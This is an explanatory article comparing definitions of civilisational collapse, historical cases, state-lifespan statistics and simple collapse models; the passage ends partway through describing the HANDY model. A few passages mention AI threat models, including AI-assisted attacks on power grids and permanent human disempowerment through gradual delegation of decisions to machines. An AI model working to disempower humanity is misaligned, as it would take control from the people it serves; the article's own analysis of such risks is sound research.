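# Pathways to civilisational collapse: how researchers define, model and compare them

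## What researchers mean by the collapse of civilisation

Civilisational collapse, or societal collapse, is the breakdown of the institutions and services that keep a large population governed and fed. Archaeologists and historians have studied it longest, and most of their cases are ancient societies such as the classic Maya. Climate scientists, philosophers and researchers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) now apply the same word to a possible future of the whole modern world. They argue over routes to collapse, meaning the causal chains that lead from a starting cause, such as warming or an AI system, to the breakdown. Some of that argument is about evidence, but much of it arises because they use the word for different events.

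From here on, collapse means a large, lasting loss of a society's capacity to govern itself and meet basic needs, unless a study defines it otherwise. A collapse is global when it affects most of the world.

### What declines in a collapse

The American anthropologist Joseph Tainter gave an influential definition of collapse in his 1988 book *The Collapse of Complex Societies*. MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *Collapse* quotes it as a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". A longer passage in *Joseph Tainter on ‘Collapse’* (2021) explains that "established" means the society had been at that level of complexity, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. If a conqueror assembled an empire and his heirs lost it within twenty years, the loss would therefore not count as a collapse.

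Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, describes complexity as differentiation in structure and behaviour, and the degree of organisation that constrains what people do. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, lists the usual features of a complex society: social ranks, specialised occupations, elites who direct economic and political life, and rules that regulate behaviour. A collapse is then a drop to a lower level of complexity. Tainter's examples are a nation-state that breaks up into chiefdoms and a chiefdom that breaks up into feuding villages, although he never says exactly what counts as a level.

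Tainter chose this variable because he thinks it explains why societies fail. In his account, societies solve problems by adding specialists, offices and regulations, all of which require labour and energy. They adopt the easiest solutions first, and later ones require more and return less. He compares this to farming, citing figures from northern Greece in which about 200 hours of work per hectare a year yields some fifteen times as much per hour as 2,000 hours does. A society whose returns have fallen this way has little in reserve when the next problem arrives.

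In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond defines collapse more broadly, as a drastic fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, over a considerable area and for an extended time. Mass death alone can therefore count as collapse, even if the political and social hierarchy survives intact. Tainter's short definition, by contrast, requires the loss to be rapid.

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a research programme on worst-case climate change, defines societal collapse as significant political fragmentation or state failure, along with a relatively rapid, enduring and significant loss of capital and "systems identity". Higher mortality and illness can follow, but the definition does not require them. Graeme Cumming and Garry Peterson, whose 2017 definition also combines loss of capital with loss of identity, say a system loses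 its identity when its key actors, its parts and the interactions among them disappear. Their examples of lost capital include falls in population, food sources and economic output.

*Climate change and the threat to civilization* (Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo, 2022) defines civilisational collapse as society's loss of the capacity to maintain essential governance functions, above all security, the rule of law and the provision of necessities such as food and water. Two of the three researchers later returned to the question with other co-authors. Their paper, *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change* (Steel, Belotti and colleagues, 2024), defines collapse as a reduction of collective capacity that brings a pervasive and difficult-to-reverse loss of basic functionality. For a whole society, basic functionality means at least meeting the population's basic needs. "Pervasive" means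 that the loss affects a majority.

Under the 2022 wording, a country whose courts and police stop working is at least close to collapse. Under the 2024 wording, it has suffered state failure, but whether its society has collapsed depends on whether local governments, firms, charities or trading networks can still keep most people fed and housed.

### Local collapse, the broken world and global collapse

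Collapse can also differ in extent. Steel and colleagues describe three scenarios of increasing severity, with climate change as the assumed cause.

In a local collapse, particular vulnerable places lose the capacity to govern and provide for their people, while civilisation elsewhere largely adapts. Steel and colleagues give the Syrian civil war as an example, which some researchers have linked to drought. Model simulations suggest that human-caused warming more than doubled the likelihood of such a drought. Steel and colleagues add that the drought did not necessarily decide the outcome, since existing political conflict and incompetent government may have been crucial. They also point to effects outside the collapsed area, such as the growth of right-wing populism in Europe in response to Syrian refugees.

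The second scenario, the broken world, takes its name from the philosopher Tim Mulgan. Cities and sometimes whole countries collapse across much of the globe. Some large cities and national governments survive, but they function badly and have persistent shortages of food and water.

Global collapse, in their sense, is more extreme still. It means that people have virtually abandoned all large urban areas, no functioning nation-state remains, and the world's population has declined significantly. This is stricter than requiring collapse in most of the world. A severe enough broken world with a handful of surviving governments would not qualify, though it would be a global collapse in the ordinary sense.

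Steel and colleagues treat global collapse as an extension of the broken world, in which further shocks cause the surviving centres to collapse too. The whole process could start small and take a century or more. They acknowledge that the collapses historians and archaeologists have studied were local, so any account of how local collapses would grow into a broken world is somewhat speculative.

### Death tolls, extinction and permanent loss

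Other terms describe how large or permanent a disaster is. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable damage worldwide. Kemp and colleagues define "global catastrophic risk" as the probability of losing 25% of the world's population, with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within a stated period of years or decades. They define "global decimation risk" in the same way, but for a loss of 10% or more. For a population of 8 billion, the thresholds are 2 billion and 800 million deaths.

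Kemp and colleagues call these thresholds partly arbitrary and offer them as rules of thumb, with 10% representing a loss that has precedent and 25% one that does not. A death count also leaves out illness, cultural loss and economic loss, which matter too. Several other researchers put the start of a global catastrophe at a 10% loss, while in 2008 Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković placed it somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths. A society that loses 11% of its people is not fundamentally different from one that loses 9%, but a numerical threshold lets people agree on whether an event has crossed it, which is much harder with a criterion such as "significant fragmentation".

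An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The idea goes back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Kemp and colleagues call the usual definition "deeply ambiguous", because judging how much potential humanity has lost requires first deciding what a good long-term future would be. They prefer to study routes to mass death and extinction, because they can do so without settling that question.

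Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of the ways AI might fail catastrophically, divide the existential category into three outcomes:

- Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that kills billions and leaves survivors falls short of it.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse means that people may live on, but the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation is gone for good.
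- Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course, along with any realistic way of regaining it. People could still be numerous and prosperous.

Extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of agency can overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki define the existential event as E = E_bio ∪ E_civ ∪ E_agency, where ∪ means that at least one of the three occurs. Calculating the probability of E therefore requires knowing how the three events are related, as well as how likely each one is. Suppose, with invented figures, that extinction has a 1% chance, irreversible collapse 2% and permanent loss of agency 3%. The chance of at least one is 6% if no two can happen together, but only 3% if extinction and collapse occur solely in futures that also contain the loss of agency.

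Showing that an event fits one of these terms therefore does not show that it fits another. A local collapse may kill too few people to be a global catastrophe, and governments may survive a global catastrophe. Even a global collapse is existential only if the loss is permanent, and a long failure to recover does not prove that recovery is impossible. Permanent disempowerment is unusual because it could happen without mass death or any interruption in the food supply, if people gradually delegated decisions to machines.

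### From a damaging event to a general failure

Definitions of collapse do not specify how a society reaches it. Kemp and colleagues break any risk into four parts: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. In one of their examples, a cyclone destroys a region's electricity network, and a deadly heatwave follows. The heatwave is the hazard. Exposure is the number of people in the hot area. Their vulnerability has risen because fans and air conditioning no longer work, so the same temperature kills more of them than it would have before the cyclone. The response is what people and authorities do, such as opening cooled shelters or repairing the power lines.

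Responses can make matters worse. A government that fears a shortage may ban food exports to protect its own citizens. Steel and colleagues list such bans, along with war, among the actions that could spread instability from one place to others. A forecast of the hazard alone, such as the degrees of warming or the capability of an AI system, leaves out three of the four things that determine the harm.

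A cascade is a chain in which one failure sets off others in connected systems. Systemic risk is the potential for such failures to spread until a whole system fails. The global financial crisis of 2007–2008 is the standard modern example. Kemp and colleagues cite it as a "synchronous failure", in which problems reinforced one another across countries and systems. The links that spread failures can also soften small shocks. Trade lets a country with a bad harvest buy grain from one with a good harvest, but a shock large enough to close the exporters' ports affects everyone who depends on them.

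*Climate Endgame* also describes some dangers as latent, meaning that they are dormant under one set of conditions and active under another. For example, a rich and orderly society could manage a warmer climate, but the same warming might prevent it from recovering after a nuclear war.

### Three events under the same definitions

The easiest way to see how the definitions differ in practice is to apply each one to the same three events: the Black Death in Europe, the end of the Soviet Union and an invented catastrophe.

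The plague reached Europe in 1347 and within about five years killed, on most estimates, between a third and three-fifths of its people. The population took well over a century to recover. This was a collapse by Diamond's definition, because the loss was drastic, continental in scale and long-lasting. It was not a collapse by Tainter's, because kings, bishops, guilds and courts continued, and England and France soon resumed their war. Nor was it one by Kemp and colleagues' definition, because Europe's states did not generally break up or fail. The needs-based definitions also suggest that it was not a collapse, because society could still meet the survivors' needs. They had more land per head, and labourers in many regions earned more than before.

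It is uncertain whether the Black Death met the 10% threshold. It may have killed 25 to 50 million people in Europe alone, or about 6% to 12% of a world population of very roughly 400 million. Deaths in Asia and North Africa would raise the figure. Whatever the death toll, the requirement of severe disruption to "global critical systems" is hard to apply to the fourteenth-century world.

The Soviet Union had existed for almost seventy years, long enough to count as established, when the fifteen republics it governed from Moscow became separate states in 1991. Diamond lists this as a collapse. It also closely fits Kemp and colleagues' definition, since the union fragmented, the ruling party and the planned economy disappeared, and output fell deeply through the 1990s. It is less clear whether it meets Tainter's definition, because the successor states kept ministries, armies and courts and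 were far from breaking up into chiefdoms. It mostly does not meet the needs-based definitions. Services deteriorated badly and male life expectancy in Russia fell by several years, but most people still had food and shelter. Tajikistan, where civil war broke out in 1992, is a stronger case of local collapse.

Suppose that a pandemic kills 12% of humanity, close to a billion people, within two years. Governments survive and keep order, but for several years they cannot get enough food or medicine to most of their citizens, and full repair takes twenty years. The death toll is above the 10% threshold and below the 25% one. Under Tainter's definition this is probably not a collapse, since no state drops to a simpler form of organisation. Diamond's definition doesn't settle the case, because it puts no numbers on "drastic" and "extended". Under the 2022 definition of Steel and colleagues it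 plausibly is a collapse, because governments have lost the ability to provide necessities. Under the 2024 definition, the answer depends on what "difficult to reverse" means. The example given there of a loss that is too brief is a three-day power cut, which is far shorter than twenty years of rebuilding.

| Definition | Black Death in Europe | End of the Soviet Union | Invented catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
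| Tainter: rapid loss of complexity | No | Arguable | Probably not |
| Diamond: wide, long loss of population or complexity | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Kemp and colleagues: fragmentation or state failure, with lasting losses | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Steel and colleagues, 2022: lost capacity to govern and provide | Probably not | Mostly no | Plausibly yes |
| Steel and colleagues, 2024: majority's basic needs unmet, hard to reverse | Probably not | Mostly no | Yes, if twenty years counts as hard to reverse |
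| 10% of humanity dead, critical systems disrupted | Uncertain | No | Yes |
| 25% of humanity dead, critical systems disrupted | No | No | No |

None of the three events is an existential catastrophe. Humanity survived the two real ones with its prospects intact, and the hypothetical one is defined to include recovery.

### The objection from oppressive empires

The sharpest objection to defining collapse as simplification or break-up is that the definition includes liberation, which makes it unclear why anyone should want to prevent collapse. In *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo observe that the disintegration of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century counts as a collapse under this definition, and that most people would celebrate it.

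Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid loss of established complexity could also include deliberate reform. He treats inequality in access to resources as one dimension of complexity, so a society that became much more equal would have become less complex, even if its variety of occupations stayed the same. Steel and colleagues add Tainter's own account of the Byzantine Empire, which in the seventh century cut back its government, let its economy reorganise around self-sufficient manors and was rejuvenated. This looks like a rapid loss of established complexity, but Tainter presents it as an escape from collapse. Similarly, replacing fossil fuels could remove oil companies, pipelines and tanker fleets within decades, which definitions based on transformation or lost identity might count as collapse even if people were better off.

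Tainter's definition is partly defensible because it is descriptive, and a student of ancient states may want a word for political simplification that leaves open whether the inhabitants suffered. He also distinguishes an empire from the country at its centre. Boris Smus's reading notes quote his remark that the Spanish, French and British lost their empires without a collapse of the administration at home. The objection therefore applies to the empire as a unit, not to Britain or France. Tainter did consider welfare, since the MIT handout also quotes his statement that in a collapse the structure that provides services "loses capability or disappears entirely". His critics dispute the assumption that complexity and services always fall together.

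Steel and colleagues instead define collapse by analogy with a house, which has collapsed when it can no longer give shelter and would have to be rebuilt to do so. A society likewise collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people. An empire can end without this happening. They apply the definition to a small island state that the sea makes uninhabitable. If its government dissolves and no other country admits its people, most of them may go without food, shelter or medical care, and the society has collapsed. If neighbouring states take them in and provide for them, the government has still collapsed but the society, in this sense, has not.

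This alternative also has drawbacks. Under its majority rule, a country where 45% of people go hungry has not collapsed. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that the list of basic needs changes over time, for example when new medicines are invented. Because the definition concerns capacity, deliberately starving a minority that the government could feed is an atrocity but not a collapse. An efficient dictatorship might not count as a collapse either.

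The needs-based view is harder for archaeologists to apply, because they can see abandoned palaces more easily than unmet needs. Researchers on the classic Maya agree that a class of warring divine kings largely disappeared around the tenth century, but they still dispute whether Maya society collapsed. On the needs-based view, the answer depends on whether the population fell through starvation, disease and war or through migration towards better opportunities, and ruins alone cannot show which. The needs-based view still seems better for comparing future dangers, because it describes what people want to avoid. The definition should also include the ability to govern, because food supplied by others does not replace a population's ability to make collective decisions.

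### How the definition changes the ranking of routes

Researchers who define collapse by deaths within a fixed period will worry most about hazards that kill quickly, such as pandemics and nuclear war. A climate-driven decline could do as much damage and rank lower. Steel and colleagues think such a collapse might take a century or more, and deaths spread over that time might never reach 25% within any window of "years or decades". Warming ranks higher under a needs-based definition because it directly threatens harvests and water supplies.

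Disinformation, false information spread on purpose, looks most dangerous to someone who defines collapse as political fragmentation. A campaign that helped split a country into hostile successor states would have caused a collapse in that sense, even if the shops stayed open. Under the needs-based definition, the same campaign would have caused a collapse only if it also damaged the supply of food, medicine or security. That would take several further steps, each of which needs evidence.

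Advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people across most consequential tasks, is the hardest pathway to classify consistently. An AI-assisted attack that shut down power grids for years could be a collapse under nearly every definition. Gradual disempowerment could leave society more complex than ever, with states intact and people well fed. In that case it would not be a collapse under Tainter's definition, Kemp and colleagues' definition or the 2024 needs-based definition, but it would still be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

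Two researchers can thus agree on every probability and disagree about priorities. Suppose, again with invented figures, that both believe warming has a 5% chance of causing a collapse from which humanity recovers after two centuries, and that AI has a 2% chance of leaving people prosperous but permanently without influence. The researcher who wants to prevent collapse will work on warming, and the one who wants to prevent existential catastrophe will work on AI.

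## What past collapses can show

Nobody has observed a global collapse, so researchers have to draw completed cases from history and archaeology. States have existed for about 5,000 years and hundreds of them have ended. Finding out why is difficult because most people who lived through these endings left no records, and those who did were rarely typical.

### How researchers infer a cause

Archaeologists who want to know why a city emptied usually begin by working out roughly when people stopped building and when they left, using pottery styles, radiocarbon measurements and the last dated inscriptions. Burnt layers and hastily built walls from that time suggest war, damaged teeth and bones suggest hunger, and old pollen in lake mud suggests that forests were cleared. A proposed cause has to come before the decline and be large enough to produce it. If a nearby town went through the same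 drought and grew, drought alone cannot explain why the city failed.

Dating is often too coarse to show whether a drought came before an abandonment. A radiocarbon date commonly has an uncertainty of several decades, so two events that look simultaneous may have been fifty years apart, in either order. Written sources are more precise, but most come from emperors, nobles and scribes. *The people's history of collapse*, a review of Luke Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), points out that these people had the most to lose. A farmer might have experienced the same collapse mainly as the end of taxation.

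### The main explanations

Resource loss is the explanation for collapse that the public knows best, largely through Diamond, who argues that the people of Easter Island ruined their society by cutting down its trees. Other researchers have proposed that exhausted soils helped cause the Maya collapse, and that Nile floods that favoured crop parasites helped cause the fall of Egypt's Middle Kingdom.

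Invasion is the traditional explanation for the end of the Western Roman Empire. Some historians also use it to explain why the Hittite state in Anatolia disappeared around 1200 BCE, when seaborne raiders were attacking the eastern Mediterranean. Earthquakes and a volcanic eruption are the usual explanations for the collapse of Minoan Crete.

Scholars have also long looked for the causes of collapse within society. In 1377 the North African historian Ibn Khaldun argued that a group wins power through *asabiyya*, or strong solidarity, and loses it as its leaders grow remote from the people they govern. A more united group from the edge of the territory then takes over, and the cycle repeats. The British historian Arnold Toynbee thought that a "creative minority" solves a society's problems until it runs out of ideas and rules by force. Roman, who reviews these theories, credits them with looking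 for the mechanism within society but objects that some depend on qualities nobody can measure, such as unity or civic virtue.

Kemp, who was first author on *Climate Endgame*, blames collapse on inequality rather than lost virtue. He uses "Goliath" for a large, hierarchical state that rules through the threat of violence. According to Noema's *Humanity's Endgame*, he thinks the features that make such a state look strong, including autocracy and complexity, hide its weaknesses. In his account, grain and other storable goods let a few people accumulate wealth, pass it on and turn it into power. Everyone else becomes poorer and less willing to defend the system, and the state eventually falls to a shock that a more equal society could have survived.

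Tainter's explanation, diminishing returns on complexity, requires neither oppression nor moral decline. Honest and competent officials would face the same problem.

### Stresses that societies had survived before

Roman objects that most of these accounts cherry-pick, because they treat the quarrel or invasion just before the end as the cause when the society had usually survived many earlier ones. The Romans had faced attacks on their frontier for centuries, the Minoans had lived through earthquakes, Maya centres had always competed with one another, and elites quarrel in every period. Scarcity is even harder to defend as a cause, because societies develop administrations and new techniques partly to deal with it, so its first effect is to make them more complex.

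This shows that an ordinary stress is not enough to cause a collapse, but it does not rule out the last invasion as the cause. The final shock may have been bigger. For example, a city that stores two years' grain will survive any number of one-year droughts but starve in the first three-year one. Chance matters as well. If each invasion has a 5% chance of destroying a state, the state has roughly even odds of surviving thirteen invasions (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51), and one can eventually succeed without any change in the state.

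Anyone who proposes a single cause therefore has to show that the shock was exceptional, that the society had become weaker since the previous shock, or that it had survived earlier ones by luck. Growing weakness usually has several sources. Poor soils reduce the taxes a government can collect, lower taxes mean fewer soldiers, and a weaker army makes the next raid more destructive. Roman wants researchers to trace such links, which he represents as feedback models, instead of listing causes. Tainter and Kemp both explain why a state might weaken over time, so their theories answer the objection better. Tainter's still needs evidence that complexity became less rewarding in the generations before the collapse, and Kemp's needs evidence that inequality grew.

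### Drought and the Classic Maya

The Classic Maya lived in dozens of rival kingdoms in what are now southern Mexico, Guatemala, Belize and Honduras. In the ninth century the kings of the southern lowlands stopped putting up dated monuments, and over the following generations most of their large cities emptied.

The argument for drought starts with chemical records of past rainfall. Water that contains the lighter form of oxygen evaporates more readily, so in dry years a lake retains a higher proportion of the heavier form, and shells in the mud at the bottom preserve that proportion. Stalagmites preserve a similar record from the rainwater that drips into caves. Two oceanographers, writing in *Science*, examined such records from three places in northern Yucatán and identified periods of reduced rainfall in the eighth and ninth centuries.

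According to Middleton (2017), in *Introducing Collapse*, the oceanographers argued that reduced rainfall lowered the land's carrying capacity (the number of people it could feed), causing a catastrophic fall in population that disrupted society. Earlier researchers had proposed severe droughts, but the oceanographers thought a moderate reduction in rain was enough, which would mean the region was unusually sensitive to rainfall.

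Middleton doubts that this explains the collapse. The oceanographers themselves describe a complex process that took two centuries, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden catastrophe that left a handful of survivors. Over two centuries, people can move, change how they live and switch their loyalty to other rulers. He also questions what collapsed, since only some of the Maya lived on the peninsula. Maya kingdoms still existed when the Spanish arrived, and the last held out until 1697.

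Geography is also a problem for the drought explanation. Northern Yucatán is drier than the south, yet Chichén Itzá and other northern cities flourished while southern ones declined. Supporters can reply that northerners drew groundwater from natural sinkholes, which much of the south lacked, and that later dry periods coincided with the north's own decline. War further complicates the order of events, since enemies overran Dos Pilas, a southern capital, in 761, well before most of the region's cities emptied.

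There is good evidence for dry periods but much weaker evidence that they were sufficient to cause collapse, because lake mud records rainfall and contains no direct measure of harvests, deaths or the authority of kings. Drought probably worsened conditions in kingdoms that were already at war, though researchers still disagree about how much.

Readers of the news rarely hear about this uncertainty. Middleton thinks prominent journals favour new and definite results, so a climate explanation reaches the public more easily than a cautious archaeological one. He gives the example of a 2012 headline in *The Times of India* announcing that climate had killed the Harappan civilisation of the Indus valley. The paper behind the headline reported that from about 3,900 years ago settlements shrank, people left many sites and the population's centre moved east.

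### Counting the endings

Researchers who compile databases of past societies hope to avoid relying too heavily on famous cases. Seshat, a historical databank that Peter Turchin and colleagues began in the 2010s, records the same kinds of facts, such as population, layers of government and religion, for several hundred past societies. Some entries are cultural periods that archaeologists distinguish by changes in pottery, tools and buildings, so the end of an entry is not always the end of a state.

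The Seshat team has also assembled a database of well over a hundred periods of severe internal trouble. For each crisis, the researchers record which of a list of consequences followed, such as population loss, civil war, conquest, fragmentation and constitutional reform, rather than assigning a single ending. They found no typical crisis. Some societies broke apart and others reformed, and no small set of factors cleanly separates the two groups. This supports Roman's complaint about single causes, and unlike most lists of collapses, the sample includes societies that recovered.

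*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) focuses on the endings of states, and gives start and end dates for over 440 of them, from the first Egyptian dynasties in about 3100 BCE up to 2021. Kemp defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that imposes rules on the population of a territory and extracts resources from it by coercion. He and Oscar Rousham drew the first entries from surveys of empires, an encyclopedia, the Seshat databank and a database of states since 1815. Where experts disagreed about a date, Kemp and Rousham recorded the earliest and latest credible estimates.

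In the main version, a state ends when historians commonly say it did. Kemp acknowledges that this groups very different events together. An ending may be the failure of a whole political and economic order, Rome's change from republic to empire, or a coup that installed a new Chinese dynasty. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge also offers a stricter version, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. That version excludes Rome's change to an empire but includes Rome's annexation of Egypt in 30 BCE, although Egyptians went on farming and paying taxes much as before. CSER warns users that many of the endings were not collapses or disasters.

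Kemp left 30 candidates out of the largest set of state lifespans because their dates were too uncertain or they might not have been states. They include the Maya, Minoan Crete, the Indus Valley civilisation and Easter Island. Several of the excluded cases dominate arguments about collapse, and statistical results from the dataset cannot settle those arguments.

*Goliath's Curse* uses both Seshat and the Mortality of States data. The lifespans alone cannot confirm the book's thesis about inequality, because in 2024 Kemp still listed coding causes and consequences as future work. For that thesis he has to rely on other evidence, including the histories of individual states. He also has to answer Roman, since inequality was present in these states from the start. He could answer that it grew, and the best available hint of something like that comes from the states' ages when they ended.

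### Whether states become fragile with age

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that actuaries use for human lives and engineers for machine parts. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, h(t), which is the chance that something of age t will end in the next short interval, given that it has lasted this long. The share still in existence at age t is then

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du),

so a researcher who knows how long many states lasted can work backwards to the risk at each age.

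Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that imperial lifetimes fit an exponential distribution, which is what a constant hazard rate produces. At a constant rate, a 200-year-old empire is no more likely to end in the coming year than a 20-year-old one. If that is right, there is a simple answer to Roman's puzzle of why societies collapsed under stresses they had survived before: every state faces much the same risk each year and eventually collapses. Kemp notes that Arbesman's sample included only 42 empires, none from after 600 CE.

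Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, reached a different result from a much larger sample, drawn from the Mortality of States data. The sample covered 324 premodern states across five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. In people, by comparison, the risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years, so almost nobody lives much beyond a hundred. Because the risk to states stops rising, a few in the sample lasted for millennia.

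The pattern in state lifespans appeared in Europe, the early Americas and China. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, increasing complexity, growing inequality and extractive institutions as possible reasons. Diamond, Tainter and Kemp offer the same explanations between them, and the lifespans fit each one equally well.

Part of the early rise could come from how the list was made. One of Kemp's tests of statehood is whether a state's institutions could function without relying on a ruler's charisma. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died would tend to fail that test and be left out of the data, which makes young states look safer than they were. Short-lived states also leave fewer traces for historians to date. The levelling-off may mean that states stop becoming more fragile after two centuries, or that the fragile ones have already collapsed by then and the survivors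 were sturdier from the beginning.

The finding is still the best quantitative evidence that states weaken with age. But the risk that rises is the risk of any kind of political ending. A dynasty overthrown by a general counts the same as a society that can no longer feed itself, so the curve does not measure the risk of collapse in the sense used in the previous section.

### Lindy's law and Gott's calculation

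A popular rule of thumb, Lindy's law, suggests the opposite. In the version that Nassim Taleb made famous, the longer something that does not wear out has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. This applies to ideas, institutions and perhaps civilisations. The law is named after a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long one another's shows would run. The writer Albert Goldman put it into print in 1964, and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot later formalised it.

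The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached much the same result in 1993 by assuming that an observer comes across a thing at a random moment in its existence. If T is its age and F the time it has left, the fraction T/(T + F) is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance of the thing lasting at least another x years is therefore T/(T + x), so it has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has.

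The table shows the chance that a state will last another century under each of the three views, which differ widely for old states. The first two rows use invented rates for illustration. The constant risk is 0.5% a year, while the ageing risk rises evenly from 0.2% a year at formation to 0.8% at 200 years and then stays there. The last row comes from Gott's formula.

| Assumption | State aged 50 | State aged 200 | State aged 400 |
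|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (Arbesman) | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Risk that rises, then levels off (Scheffer and colleagues) | 61% | 45% | 45% |
| Falling risk (Lindy and Gott) | 33% | 67% | 80% |

The last row has some historical support. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lengths followed a power law, a distribution in which the risk of ending falls with age. But 22 cases are very few for distinguishing one curve from another. Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, also told Washington State University that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years, which a power law would not predict. For states, the larger sample is more convincing. Lindy's law could still hold for longer-lived things, such as Chinese writing or the idea of a Chinese empire, both of which outlasted every dynasty.

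Gott also applied his formula to humanity. With 95% confidence, the present moment falls outside the first 2.5% and the last 2.5% of our species' existence. If only 2.5% has passed, the remaining 97.5% will be 39 times as long as the past. If 97.5% has passed, what remains is one thirty-ninth of it. For a species about 200,000 years old,

200,000 / 39 ≈ 5,100 years and 200,000 × 39 = 7.8 million years.

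Roman notes that the upper figure is comparable to the lifetimes of mammal species, so it is at least of the right order of magnitude. But it is over 1,500 times the lower figure. A related argument uses birth order instead of time. If there is a 95% chance that we are not among the first 5% of all humans, and 60 billion have been born so far, then there is a 95% chance that at most 1.2 trillion ever will be. Converting this limit into years requires guesses about past and future populations, and Roman again gets a range from thousands to millions of years.

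The width of the range is only part of the reason it can't guide decisions. Gott's formula puts the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years at about 1 in 2,000, and it would have given practically the same figure in 1900, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon. The figure wouldn't change if governments scrapped or doubled their arsenals, because the only input is how long humans have existed. The result also depends heavily on what is measured. The world has had nuclear weapons since 1945, and the same formula predicts that it will have them for between about two and 3,200 more years. Roman also doubts the formula's starting assumption, because population and technology have changed so fast in recent decades that the present may well be a special time. Even a precise estimate of extinction risk wouldn't measure the risk of collapse, since a species can survive the collapse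 of all its states.

### What carries over to an industrial world

The most transferable finding is that a shock's effect depends on the condition of the society it hits. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist and co-author of the ageing study, told Washington State University that droughts and other catastrophes are often "just triggers that are effective, or not", depending on what is happening inside a society. Scheffer thinks perceived unfairness and scarcity, which climatic extremes make worse, can still lead to violence. Both claims are plausible for modern states, which also have to tax, feed and persuade their populations. Tim Lenton, another co-author, adds that some past societies survived their crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do so.

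The numbers are harder to apply to modern states. The United States turned 250 in 2026, which would put it on the flat, high-risk part of the curve, but the curve is based on agrarian states without mass elections, modern medicine or industrial energy. Those differences could make a modern state safer or more fragile, and pre-industrial lifespans cannot show which.

Past collapses were also regional. When the southern Maya cities failed, people could move to places that still functioned, and most of them already knew how to grow food. A modern city depends on fuel, electricity and spare parts that may come from another continent, and in a global failure its people would have no unaffected region to turn to. The databases include hundreds of states that ended while others carried on, but no case of a whole worldwide economy failing.

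None of those past collapses involved nuclear weapons or AI. An ancient army could burn the crops of the province it was marching through, but a large nuclear war could put enough soot into the upper atmosphere to ruin harvests in countries that took no part in it. AI lacks even a partial precedent, because no earlier society could hand over its decisions to machines.

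## Mathematical models of collapse

No worldwide economy has ever failed, so some researchers use simulations to study how one could. They make assumptions about how population, food, resources and pollution affect one another, then calculate the results. Two of the best-known models are HANDY, which has only four equations, and World3, a much larger early-1970s model of the world economy. In both, collapse means a steep fall in population and production, which is close to Diamond's definition. Neither model includes government, so neither can simulate a government's failure.

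### From a loop to equations

Many modellers start with a causal loop diagram, a drawing of variables joined by arrows. An arrow has a plus sign if a rise in the first variable raises the second, and a minus sign if a rise in the first lowers the second. Roman illustrates the method with an argument that the English economist Thomas Malthus made in 1798. A larger population eats more, so the arrow from population to available food has a minus sign. More food lets more people survive, so the return arrow has a plus sign. Modellers call this a balancing loop, because a rise in population reduces the available food, which brings the population back down.

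The economist Ester Boserup later added a reinforcing loop. She argued that a growing population pushes farmers to adopt more intensive methods, which produce more food and allow further growth. Whether the population levels off depends on which loop is stronger, which the signs on the arrows don't show.

Equations supply the missing quantities. Suppose a valley can feed K people and that its population P grows in proportion to the spare food:

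dP/dt = g(K − P),

where dP/dt is the yearly change in population. If K is 1 million, P is 500,000 and g is 0.02, the population grows by 10,000 a year. Growth slows as P approaches a million, and P never passes it.

Now suppose that people respond to the food supply of τ years ago, perhaps because stored grain hides a shortage:

dP/dt = g(K − P(t − τ)).

The diagram has the same variables, arrows and signs as before, but the outcome can be very different. If gτ is greater than 1/e (about 0.37), the population overshoots K and swings around it. If gτ is greater than π/2, the swings keep growing. For g = 0.02, those thresholds are reached at delays of about 18 and 79 years.

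Peter Turchin, co-founder of Seshat, thinks historians need mathematics. According to Roman, Turchin argues that verbal arguments work when causes simply add up but tend to mislead when there are feedbacks and time lags. Tainter replies that equations cannot capture the full complexity of a society. Both can be right, since a model can show the effect of a delay without including everything else that matters.

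### HANDY: four equations for people, nature and wealth

Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, adapted a standard model of wolves and rabbits. People are the predators and nature is the prey. Unlike wolves, people can store a surplus, and an elite takes an unequal share of it. With C for commoners, E for elites, N for nature and W for stored wealth, the equations are

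dC/dt = β_C C − α_C C

dE/dt = β_E E − α_E E

dN/dt = γN(λ − N) − δCN

dW/dt = δCN − fsC − fκsE.

The first two equations add births and subtract deaths. Each class has a fixed birth rate β and a death rate α that depends on how much its members consume.

In the third equation, γN(λ − N) is nature's regrowth, which is zero when nature is at its maximum λ and fastest when N is half of λ. The term δCN is the amount commoners extract, where δ measures how much each worker takes, while elites manage the work and extract nothing.

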